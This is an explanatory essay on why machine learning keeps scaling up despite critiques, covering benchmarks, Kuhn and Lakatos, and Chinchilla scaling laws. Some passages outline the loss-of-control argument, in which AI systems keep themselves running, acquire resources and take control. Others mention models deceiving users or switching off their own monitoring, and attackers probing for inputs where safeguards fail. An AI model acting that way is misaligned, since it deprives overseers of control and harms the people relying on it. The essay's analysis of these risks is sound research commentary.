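# Why machine learning research keeps scaling up despite safety critiques

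## What scaling research is and what its critics say

Scaling, in machine learning, means improving models mainly by using more parameters, more data and more computing power, either in training or when a model answers a question. Since about 2012 it has been the main route to more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The frontier laboratories, which train the most capable models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rely on it. Critics have objected throughout. Some think it will stop producing gains, some point to harm it already does, and some fear that it will work too well. Scaling appears to have continued regardless, and the question is why. The explanation need not involve any fault, since scientists have often been right to carry on despite good objections. Some of these objections may also have had more effect than the spending suggests at first glance.

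### Models, parameters, data and compute

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or half a sentence, into an output, such as the name of an object or a likely next word. Most of the models discussed here are artificial neural networks, which *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) describes as large sets of simple units. No unit can recognise anything by itself. The network's behaviour depends on how strongly the units influence one another, and each of those strengths is a number called a parameter. ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition network, has more than 23 million parameters.

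Designers set the parameters by training the network, not by hand. They run examples, called training data, through the network and use a formula to measure how far each output is from the target. A learning rule, usually backpropagation, then works out how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. For a language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Scaling such a model means giving it more connections and more training data, which takes more compute.

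AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, set the pattern for scaling research. Its makers trained it on a few graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that do many calculations in parallel, and it beat systems that had needed tens of thousands of ordinary processors. They wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) calculate in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that the parameter count of large models doubles every five months, while the price of a gigabyte of memory has hardly changed in a decade. In 2013 a games console could do the computation for a notable model in a day, but by 2020 even the largest supercomputer needed more than a day. Cheaper hardware cannot account for growth at that rate. People repeatedly decided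 to spend more, and those decisions need an explanation.

Capability research is work whose main aim is to make models able to do more. Safety research is work whose main aim is to make models do what their makers intend, or to detect and limit harm when they do not. The definitions refer to main aims because one technique can serve both. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, includes an example in its ethics and safety chapter, chaired by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell. Developers now guide leading models with instructions in plain English, such as to prefer the reply that a peaceful and wise person might give. A model that responds to such instructions is both safer and a better product.

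### Three different objections

Strictly speaking, a safety critique is an argument that the present direction of research creates unacceptable risk or harm and that researchers should change, slow or stop it. In public debate, people tend to mix three arguments under this term, one of which is not really about safety.

The insufficiency critique holds that scaling will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as able as a person across the whole range of intellectual work. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, AMI. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, sets out his arithmetic. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online, which is roughly 100 terabytes at three bytes a token. A four-year-old has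 been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about as much data through sight alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

Raw bytes are a crude measure, since one moment of vision largely repeats the moment before, while text is already condensed. A laboratory could also accept the conclusion, add video, and keep scaling. But LeCun has other evidence. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted in Seoul in October 2026 that language models excel at programming and mathematics, but said that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

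*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that scale turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence", in which the system covers more of the tasks it implicitly trained for, but its structure stays fixed and still depends on human design choices. Training on more video would not answer this criticism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the dispute over whether more compute will keep delivering gains from the dispute over whether those gains would ever add up to general intelligence. A person can answer yes to the first and no to the second. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes one possible reason for that position among the ways scaling could reach a ceiling: a model that has learned from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data.

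Many researchers shared these doubts in the AAAI panel's survey, where 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a verdict on language models, but the panel had asked about current approaches more broadly. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion inside the frontier laboratories. It also dates from early 2025, before the models of the past year and a half.

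The present-harm critique concerns what models do now. Varoquaux and colleagues report that training a single language model has emitted up to 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that within a few weeks of commercial release, answering users takes more energy than training did. Microsoft and Google both announced in 2024 that AI's demand for energy would make them miss their climate targets. Greater efficiency may not help, because it encourages more use. AlexNet greatly reduced the hardware needed, but its successors used far more hardware than its predecessors had.

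Larger datasets also create problems. LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images, had a higher proportion of problematic content in its larger versions. One investigator found child sexual abuse material in it, and dozens of image generators have trained on versions of it. Nobody can properly document collections of this size, and those that researchers have examined represent some communities much better than others, which is a source of bias in the models. Demand for data also gives companies an incentive to record what people click on and search for. When training costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a handful of firms decide what to build. Varoquaux and colleagues do not claim that scale is useless, but they argue that performance on many tasks levels off as models grow. Their case relies on this, because the downsides of scaling are harder to justify when it improves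 performance only slightly.

The loss-of-control critique starts from the opposite expectation. Alan Turing gave its conclusion in 1951: "We should have to expect the machines to take control." In the AAAI chapter's version of the argument, machines come to exceed people in general ability. Somebody has to specify their objectives, which is notoriously hard to do correctly, as King Midas found when he got exactly what he asked for. The machines will therefore very probably pursue something other than what people want. Almost any objective is easier to reach for a system that keeps itself running and acquires resources, so such a system would have reason to do both, and people would be unable to prevent it. Sceptics dispute several of these steps. LeCun denies that language models will exceed people in general ability. Others doubt that a trained model has objectives in the sense the argument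 needs, or expect engineers to catch the errors while they are still small. Conitzer and Russell are less confident, and call today's methods of aligning models with human wishes "extremely brittle".

The people who make these last two critiques have sometimes been at odds. After AI researchers had several times promised too much and lost funding, they learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Those who worried about discrimination and surveillance found a place in academia more easily, and some of them suspected companies of exaggerating the risk of extinction to distract from harms already under way. Conitzer and Russell consider the split misleading because safety also concerns present dangers, such as an unsafe car, and building something with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical as well as unsafe.

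The insufficiency and loss-of-control critiques are in deeper tension, because the first complaint is that scaling is too weak and the second is that it is too strong. If progress stalls, the case that scaling is a dead end gets stronger and an uncontrollable machine seems more distant. If a new model does something that sceptics had ruled out, the insufficiency critique gets weaker and Turing's premise comes closer to being true. A researcher who has seen one forecast of a plateau fail may come to distrust critics in general, although the failure was, if anything, a reason to listen harder to the others. The two critiques are still partly compatible, since a system can do great damage without being generally intelligent, and a person may believe both that language models are a dead end and that whatever replaces them will be hard to control. Neither forecast changes the harm from carbon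 already emitted and private data already exposed.

### Paradigms, programmes and anomalies

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian, made scientists' persistence in the face of objections a central subject of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm, in the narrow sense, is an achievement that a community takes as its example of good work. In the broad sense, it is all the theory, tools and values that the community shares. Normal science is research inside a paradigm. Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles, because the researcher assumes that a solution exists, and failing to find it discredits the researcher. Researchers mostly set aside anomalies, which are results that they did not expect and cannot easily explain or accept. If troublesome anomalies accumulate until researchers lose confidence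 in the paradigm, the field is in crisis, and a revolution follows when a rival paradigm takes over. Kuhn insisted that scientists do not abandon a paradigm because of anomalies alone, but only when they have another to adopt.

The history of Newton's theory of gravity shows how reasonable it can be to keep a theory despite a known discrepancy. For sixty years the theory yielded only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point at which the moon comes closest to the Earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics, not the law. Astronomers were just as patient about a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Einstein's general relativity eventually showed that in this case the law was wrong. Nobody at the time could have told from the size of the discrepancies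 which one was due to a faulty law.

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted a way to tell sensible persistence from stubbornness. He judged whole research programmes, each with a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when something goes wrong. Logic permits this because a prediction follows only from the core and belt together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is false but not which one. In the case of the moon, the laws of motion and gravity were the core, and Clairaut's corrections were part of the belt.

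For Lakatos, a research programme is progressive if each new version predicts facts that nobody otherwise had reason to expect and some of those predictions turn out true, as when Halley used Newton's mechanics to work out when and where a comet would return. It is degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its predictions keep failing and its members explain the failures afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* stresses that this is a matter of degree and that a degenerating programme can recover, so the test doesn't set a date after which it is irrational to continue.

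For scaling, the hard core would be the assumption that more parameters, data and compute make models more capable. The protective belt would hold whatever researchers are willing to adjust, such as the network design, the data mixture and the stage at which to spend compute. The fit is loose, since scaling is an engineering practice as much as a theory, but the defensive moves look similar. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) mentions researchers who blame a failure on too little data or compute. That explanation may be correct, but it turns a failure of scaling into a reason to scale further.

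### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

Most of Kuhn's anomalies are failures of performance, as when astronomers use a theory to predict the moon's position and then observe it somewhere else. The equivalent in machine learning is a model failing at a task its makers expected it to manage. Doerig and colleagues, who use neural networks to study the brain, use such failures to guide their research. When a deliberately distorted image fools a network but not a person, they infer that the network lacks some mechanism and look for it.

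An anomaly of safety differs in that the model succeeds at something nobody wanted it to do. The AAAI chapter cites a system intended to avoid highly toxic molecules. Flipping a single sign was enough to make it generate them, using the same ability and without any malfunction.

Researchers in the scaling programme expect a larger model to be able to do more. If it fails a task, that contradicts the expectation, and they have to revise something in the programme's core or belt. A model that deceives its users, or teaches a novice to make a poison, does not contradict the expectation. It has shown one more ability, which a scaling researcher could fairly count as confirmation. Such an event contradicts a separate belief, that developers can control which abilities a model uses and for whom. Safety research can try to repair that belief without changing the core. So even a grave accident gives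 no reason to think that scaling does not work, though it may give an excellent moral or political reason to stop.

Some performance failures are also safety problems. Chatbots, for example, state falsehoods as fact, which harms people who rely on them. Varoquaux and colleagues observe that product developers want larger models partly to reduce these errors, so a complaint about harm becomes an argument for scale. Kuhn also allowed that practical problems can help make an anomaly urgent, as when discrepancies in Ptolemy's astronomy interfered with designing calendars. A safety anomaly might become urgent in the same way if it kept customers from using models or led governments to ban them. Even then, on Kuhn's account, researchers would need an alternative paradigm before they gave up scaling.

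### What would count as persistence

Whether the field has kept scaling up depends on what one measures. Papers show what researchers study, and most researchers cannot afford to train a frontier model. Much of the machine learning in daily use is also small. Industry surveys find that linear models and decision trees, which are old and inexpensive methods, remain the most common. Large investments, however, still go to scaling. Meta spent an estimated $18 billion on GPUs in 2024, and in early 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest more than $100 billion in infrastructure. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun's company has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. That is a large sum for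 a rival approach, but only about a hundredth of the Stargate plan.

Total compute can also grow when training runs do not, because a laboratory might stop enlarging its biggest run and use the compute to let models work longer on each answer. That would still be scaling and, in Lakatos's terms, a repair to the protective belt. The direction of research would have changed if money had moved to methods that depend much less on size, or if total compute had stopped growing while laboratories could still pay for more. A laboratory might also delay a release or add safeguards because of a critique. Measures of papers, money, compute and training runs would not show this, so growth in all four would not prove that laboratories had ignored the critics.

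## How benchmarks narrowed the field to one approach

Researchers choose projects partly by what their colleagues will accept as progress. In machine learning, that has mostly meant a better score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can compare models. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that this way of judging work prepared the field for scaling and then kept it scaling. They interviewed 45 people, read archives and counted papers. They divide the history into three eras: symbolic AI (1956 to 1987), when most researchers tried to build intelligence out of explicit rules; benchmarking (1987 to 2011); and deep learning (2012 to 2021), which uses neural networks with many layers. They conclude that by the end of the third era AI research had become a monoculture, a field in which one approach has crowded out the others.

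### Why funders wanted a score

In the first era the main funder was DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which gave large grants to a few elite groups with few conditions. Some of its programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, and the grantees had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass one another in front of them. One manager judged projects by watching the speakers for nervousness. Researchers demonstrated their theories on toy problems, such as moving simulated blocks, and could seldom show that the theories would work on harder ones. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which drew conclusions from hand-written if-then rules. The systems fell far short of their promoters' promises, and funding collapsed.

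Speech recognition had lost its funders' trust earlier. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest to show the agency what it was getting for its money. Every team would work on the same task, and DARPA would score their systems on recordings they had not seen. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods. This became the Common Task Framework, and DARPA had the money and authority to make it the norm. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) points out that Bill Highleyman had outlined much of the framework in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition and had mailed his data to other researchers.

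In the first contest, in 1987, Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won easily the next year, when five more teams took part. The proportion of words a system gets right is a crude measure because it counts all words equally, however much they matter to the meaning. But scoring systems this way settled a dispute in two years that decades of argument had not. Other branches of AI copied the format, and a record score gradually became almost a requirement for publication at the leading conferences, although it was never enough by itself.

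### What goes into the score

Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a benchmark: a problem, a dataset split into a part for training and a part for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early example, the problem is to say which digit from 0 to 9 appears in a small grey image. The error of a model *f* on *n* evaluation items is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

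where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from it. For MNIST, ℓ can simply be 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one, so that the formula gives the share of mistakes. Nothing enters it except the model's answers. Two models that give the same answers get the same score, even if one of them needed a thousand times more data or electricity, and even if nobody can explain how it works.

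During the benchmarking era, researchers also had ways to judge methods by more than their benchmark accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods can learn from few. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced a theory in which a good learning algorithm had to be accurate while using limited data and computation. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory traded accuracy off against simplicity. Several families of methods were about equally accurate, so researchers could choose among them for other reasons. For example, decision trees were easy to explain, and support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin, had attractive mathematical guarantees.

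For about 25 years, benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods, and they may even have protected that variety, since any method with a good score was worth considering. Benchmarks alone therefore did not narrow the field to one approach. The variety shrank when one family of methods turned out to be much better than the rest at using extra data and compute to improve accuracy.

### ImageNet and the change of standards

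ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled images. From 2010 to 2017 it was the basis of an annual contest to sort images into 1,000 classes. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years, and the best error rate was 25.8%. The only deep learning entry in 2012, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet closely resembled a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000.

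Dotan and Milli ask why deep learning's 2012 ImageNet victory mattered so much. In the previous sixteen months, Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision contests with deep networks and made far less of an impression. Deep learning was still poor at causal and logical reasoning, but nobody treated those failures as decisive. ImageNet stood out for its size. In 2010 its contest had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images, while its better-established rival, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and 19,737 images. When ImageNet's makers first described it in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of objects before a computer could recognise one reliably. After 2012 many researchers took the value of huge datasets for granted. The compute behind leading results, which had been doubling every two years, began to double about every three and a half months.

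Dotan and Milli illustrate their argument with a sketch of two crossing curves that plot performance against the amount of training data. Model A performs better when data are scarce and model B when they are plentiful. Neither model is better in general, so whoever decides how much data the models get largely decides which one wins. One could draw the same sketch with compute in place of data, and deep learning behaves like model B in both cases.

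Commitment to a type of model changes how much data and computing power researchers use in their tests. Those who believe in a model that needs a lot of both collect larger datasets and buy more chips. Google and Facebook wrote free software that made neural networks much easier to build, and Nvidia designed chips for training them. These resources became part of the field's ordinary working conditions, under which that type of model wins. Dotan and Milli compare this to Kuhn's claim that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning they lack a common standard of comparison. They need only a modest version of the claim, in which supporters of two types of model can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about which tests count.

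The graph is a sketch that does not plot measured data, and the argument does not establish that the field chose badly. Data and fast chips had become easier to get, and a company with a billion photographs has good reason to care about the right-hand side of the graph. Dotan and Milli reply that having a resource does not settle whether researchers should ignore the loss of privacy, the pollution and the dependence on the few firms that can afford it. Their argument has more trouble with the timing, because ImageNet's makers assembled their data before neural networks came back into favour, and the contest ran for two years without one. Commitment to deep learning therefore cannot explain the original move to large datasets, though it may well explain why hardly anyone returned to smaller ones.

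### How far the alternatives declined

Koch and Peterson searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels of 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues, for keywords belonging to five approaches. They then estimated the rate at which new papers on each approach appeared. The rate for deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson count this as a decline for the other approaches, because the field was growing fast and their share of it shrank.

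The publication counts are weaker evidence than the word "monoculture" suggests. Work on older methods continued at about its previous volume while deep learning grew. The counts would also look the same if deep learning were simply the better tool. Koch and Peterson rely on their interviews and an argument about careers to show that benchmarks were part of the cause. If a paper's importance depends on beating the record, the safest plan is to start from the current record-holder, which is a deep network, and alter it slightly. This argument is plausible, but the publication data do not test it, and they do not cover the years of ChatGPT and its successors.

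A few organisations also supply most of the tests. Koch told AIhub in 2022 that datasets from about 12 institutions account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. DARPA used to choose the problems openly, as the funder. Now a researcher who uses a popular dataset adopts someone else's choice of problem, often without much thought.

Once deep networks were winning on benchmarks, it was hard to judge them any other way. Backpropagation does not guarantee that a network will reach the best solution, so theorems about accuracy were less useful. Researchers valued simplicity less when larger networks predicted better than small ones. Reviewers also cannot follow the reasoning of a model with billions of parameters the way they can follow the branches of a decision tree. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences,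 compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun was furious, but he did not claim that a theory explaining deep learning existed. He replied that avoiding effective methods because nobody yet understands them is like looking for lost keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

Koch and Peterson give this opacity a larger role in the revised version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*. The 2024 title uses the phrase "set the stage" for benchmarking's role in deep learning, which suggests that benchmarking came first and made deep learning possible. The revision describes a symbiosis. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and the opacity of those networks weakens what the study calls organic evaluation, the slow weighing of many qualities through peer review and citation. As organic evaluation weakens, researchers depend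 more on benchmarks. The 2024 version contained most of these elements, but it discussed opacity mainly in relation to how other sciences might change. The feedback loop in the revision better explains why a standard that funders imposed in the 1980s outlived their control.

### What influential papers praise

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) looked for the field's priorities in the 100 most highly cited papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every property the text presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them, for a final list of 59.

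| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Valued building on past work | 88% |
| Valued quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Did not mention any need of society | 68% |
| Did not mention any possible harm | 98% |

Of the two papers that mentioned harm, one discussed it and the other only noted that it was possible. None of the 100 mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. These figures come from the final version, while *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites a 2021 version and puts performance at 87%.

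Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources. Many of the others presented efficiency as a way to run larger models or use larger datasets on the same equipment, which helps scaling. The papers also used "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy, where another field might have used them to mean a safer product.

Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed, but substantially on whether it discussed harm (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the 98% is one of the more reliable results. It is less certain what that figure implies about the researchers. Conference papers are short, and an author with a faster method for a standard optimisation problem may have had no particular harm to discuss. That explanation does not apply to the papers on face-swapping or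 on identifying people in images, which did not mention harm either. The sample is also old, and Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers rather than a representative sample of the field. Their study does not show that praising performance earns citations. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), a later study of the same kind, leaves the link between values and citations to future work.

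NeurIPS now lists safety among its topics, requires ethics review, and has given awards to work on alignment, the effort to make models act on human intentions and values. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites these changes as signs that attention has shifted, but argues that the method of judging papers has not.

### Properties without an agreed score

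Suppose one team makes a model two points more accurate and another makes an equally accurate model less likely to deceive its users. The first team can report its result in a form that every reviewer recognises. The second must first persuade reviewers that its definition of deception is right and that its test detects deception. A reviewer who disagrees with either claim may see no result at all. Recht has compared machine learning to a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps whatever variations score best. On his account, the field fixates on goals it can approach in small measurable steps and ignores the others, which can happen even if nobody is hostile to safety.

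Lotfi and colleagues think the difficulty goes beyond a shortage of good tests. Unlike whether a photograph contains a bird, whether a system is safe, interpretable or aligned depends, in their view, on standards that people have to work out together and often dispute. Researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions of alignment and proved that some reasonable criteria of fairness cannot all hold at once. If the field adopts a convenient score too early, it may keep improving at the wrong thing.

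They draw the line too sharply. Whether a model has given working instructions for a poison, or has switched off its own monitoring, is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's deliberation. People dispute which of these facts matter and how much risk is acceptable. But even where the facts are clear, benchmark scores are a poor measure of safety. They are averages that usually give each item the same weight, so a model that makes one catastrophic mistake in ten thousand answers scores 99.99%. And as Freiesleben and Zezulka explain, the score predicts performance on new items only if those items come from the same population as the test items. Somebody who wants to misuse a model breaks this condition by searching for the inputs on which its safeguards fail.

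Safety also has benchmarks, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, though some of them largely track general capability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, cites a survey in which 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, so companies may have legal reasons to care about scores that earn little credit at conferences. Eriksson and colleagues also conclude that competition often puts record performance ahead of wider social concerns. Regulators who adopt the field's tests may also adopt this bias, which would be harder to correct in law than in a leaderboard.

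### The defence of benchmarks

The statistician David Donoho attributes the field's speed to "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers share their data and code and compete on a common challenge, so anyone can check a result and start improving on it the same day. Critics of benchmarks have to take this seriously because AI research spent three decades without a common measure, and its leaders ended up in separate camps that could not settle their disagreements. A contest can also help outsiders gain recognition. Most computer vision researchers had given up on LeCun's kind of network before 2012, and a jury of respected experts might have rejected AlexNet.

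In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts much of the case against benchmarks. But he reports that, for image recognition, the common fear that models tuned to one test by thousands of researchers would learn only its quirks was largely unfounded. Accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, but the ranking of the models mostly does. In the most demanding test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different as possible in every other way. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. This counts against the idea that deep networks won because of some peculiarity of ImageNet. It does not answer Dotan and Milli's argument, because ImageNot is as large as ImageNet and so does not test whether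 the ranking changes with dataset size.

Hardt does not think that this stability extends to language models. They train on much of the internet, and nobody outside the company that made a model can tell how much its training prepared it for the test. One remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Popular benchmarks also now combine many tasks into one ranking, which raises the problems of a voting system. For example, adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. And when models become better than the people who mark their answers, researchers run short of ways to test them. Another model can act as the judge, but if it is no better than the model it is judging, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. So the best evidence for benchmarks comes from the 2010s, and the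 evidence is weaker for the systems that now get most of the money.

Lotfi and colleagues object that benchmarks can only select among ideas that somebody has kept working on, though they do not deny that benchmarks worked. Support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and the field moved to them. Neural networks survived because a few people continued to study them. The mathematical core of backpropagation appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on numerical error that did not mention neural networks. Nobody could have set a benchmark for it, because nobody knew that the field would need it. One reply is that all such examples come from ideas that eventually succeeded, and that the lost ones are invisible. Lotfi and colleagues concede this, and compare their case to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison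 supports keeping some variety, but it does not show how much accuracy is worth giving up for it.

### Other ways to judge a paper

Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but add other ways for papers to be accepted. A conference could score submissions under several systems, one favouring performance and another novelty, and take the best papers from each. It could choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, and treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of originality. They also want long-term funding, and places to publish work whose goals are still being defined, as they are in much of safety research.

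*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes making ideas the unit of progress. A paper would state an idea about how models work, derive a "signature" that should be visible if the idea is right, and run an experiment to look for it. One case is mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples with correspondingly blended labels. The idea is that this makes the model behave more smoothly between examples. The signature is that its output should change at a roughly steady rate as one example gradually turns into another, which anyone can measure on a modest computer. Reviewers would not reject such a paper for failing to set a record. A safety researcher who had found out why models deceive could publish that finding before knowing how to prevent the deception.

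Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to interpret benchmark results more carefully, without changing the competition itself. Researchers would state what they want to conclude from a score, list the assumptions the conclusion needs, gather evidence for and against each, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, the claim that a model makes fewer errors on ImageNet needs fewer assumptions than the claim that the field is getting better at recognising images.

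These reforms depend on editors, reviewers and authors, so they would mainly affect academic research. OpenAI submits its papers to peer review only occasionally, according to Koch and Peterson. A laboratory can sell a better model whether or not a conference accepts the paper about it.

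## How scaling laws made larger models the safe bet

A frontier model can cost billions of dollars, so laboratories don't train several at full size and keep the best. Since 2020 they have instead trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to their errors, and extended it to predict the errors of larger models before training them. The formula for such a curve is called a scaling law. As DeepTech's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, laboratories use it to decide whether the next model is worth training, and how to train it.

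### From a hunch to a forecast

Some researchers believed in scaling before they had a formula for it. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, wrote an internal essay called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Roose reports in *The Essay That Started the AI Race* that Amodei had seen a speech-recognition system at Baidu improve as its makers added data and compute, and thought most of his colleagues were being too clever. He compared intelligence to a snowflake, which forms by itself under the right conditions but can't be assembled with tweezers. He thought some safety researchers made the same mistake when they designed elaborate protocols. Several early employees told Roose that the essay had changed their minds, but it gave them no way to predict how much a model would improve if they doubled its budget.

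In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues tested translation, image classification, language modelling and speech recognition, and found that error fell as a power law of the amount of training data. This means that each doubling of the data cut error by the same proportion, which gives a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The slope depended mostly on the task. Changing the network's design moved the whole line up or down but hardly altered its slope, so a better design gave a one-time gain, while adding data kept reducing error. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar lines for language models when they varied parameters, data or compute.

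Larger models offered only modest returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes as odd the rush to spend that followed graphs showing such steeply rising costs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) partly explains it by arguing that the laws make progress predictable despite diminishing returns. A larger model that will reduce error by a small, known amount for a known price is much easier to finance than a new idea that might transform the field or might fail. Managers can compare the forecast with the price, check during training whether the model is improving as predicted, and stop early if it is not. Researchers can also be fairly sure of having a result to report.

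In a 2024 interview quoted in OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's early faith in scale a "religious level belief". By his account, once the scaling results came in, the sensible response was to keep going.

### The formula and a worked example

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained:

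L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not fully predictable. A and B set how much error comes from having too few parameters and too little data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those two errors shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

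Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations. On a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens, and the loss formula can be used to find the split that gives the lowest loss. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, its earlier and very large model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data.

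| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that always remains (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's shortage of data added almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size did, so making it even larger would have been a poor use of money. Chinchilla's total loss was only slightly lower than Gopher's. In terms of perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, Gopher was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7.3 equally likely tokens, and Chinchilla as someone choosing among 6.9. Yet Chinchilla consistently did better on benchmarks, and on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points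 above Gopher.

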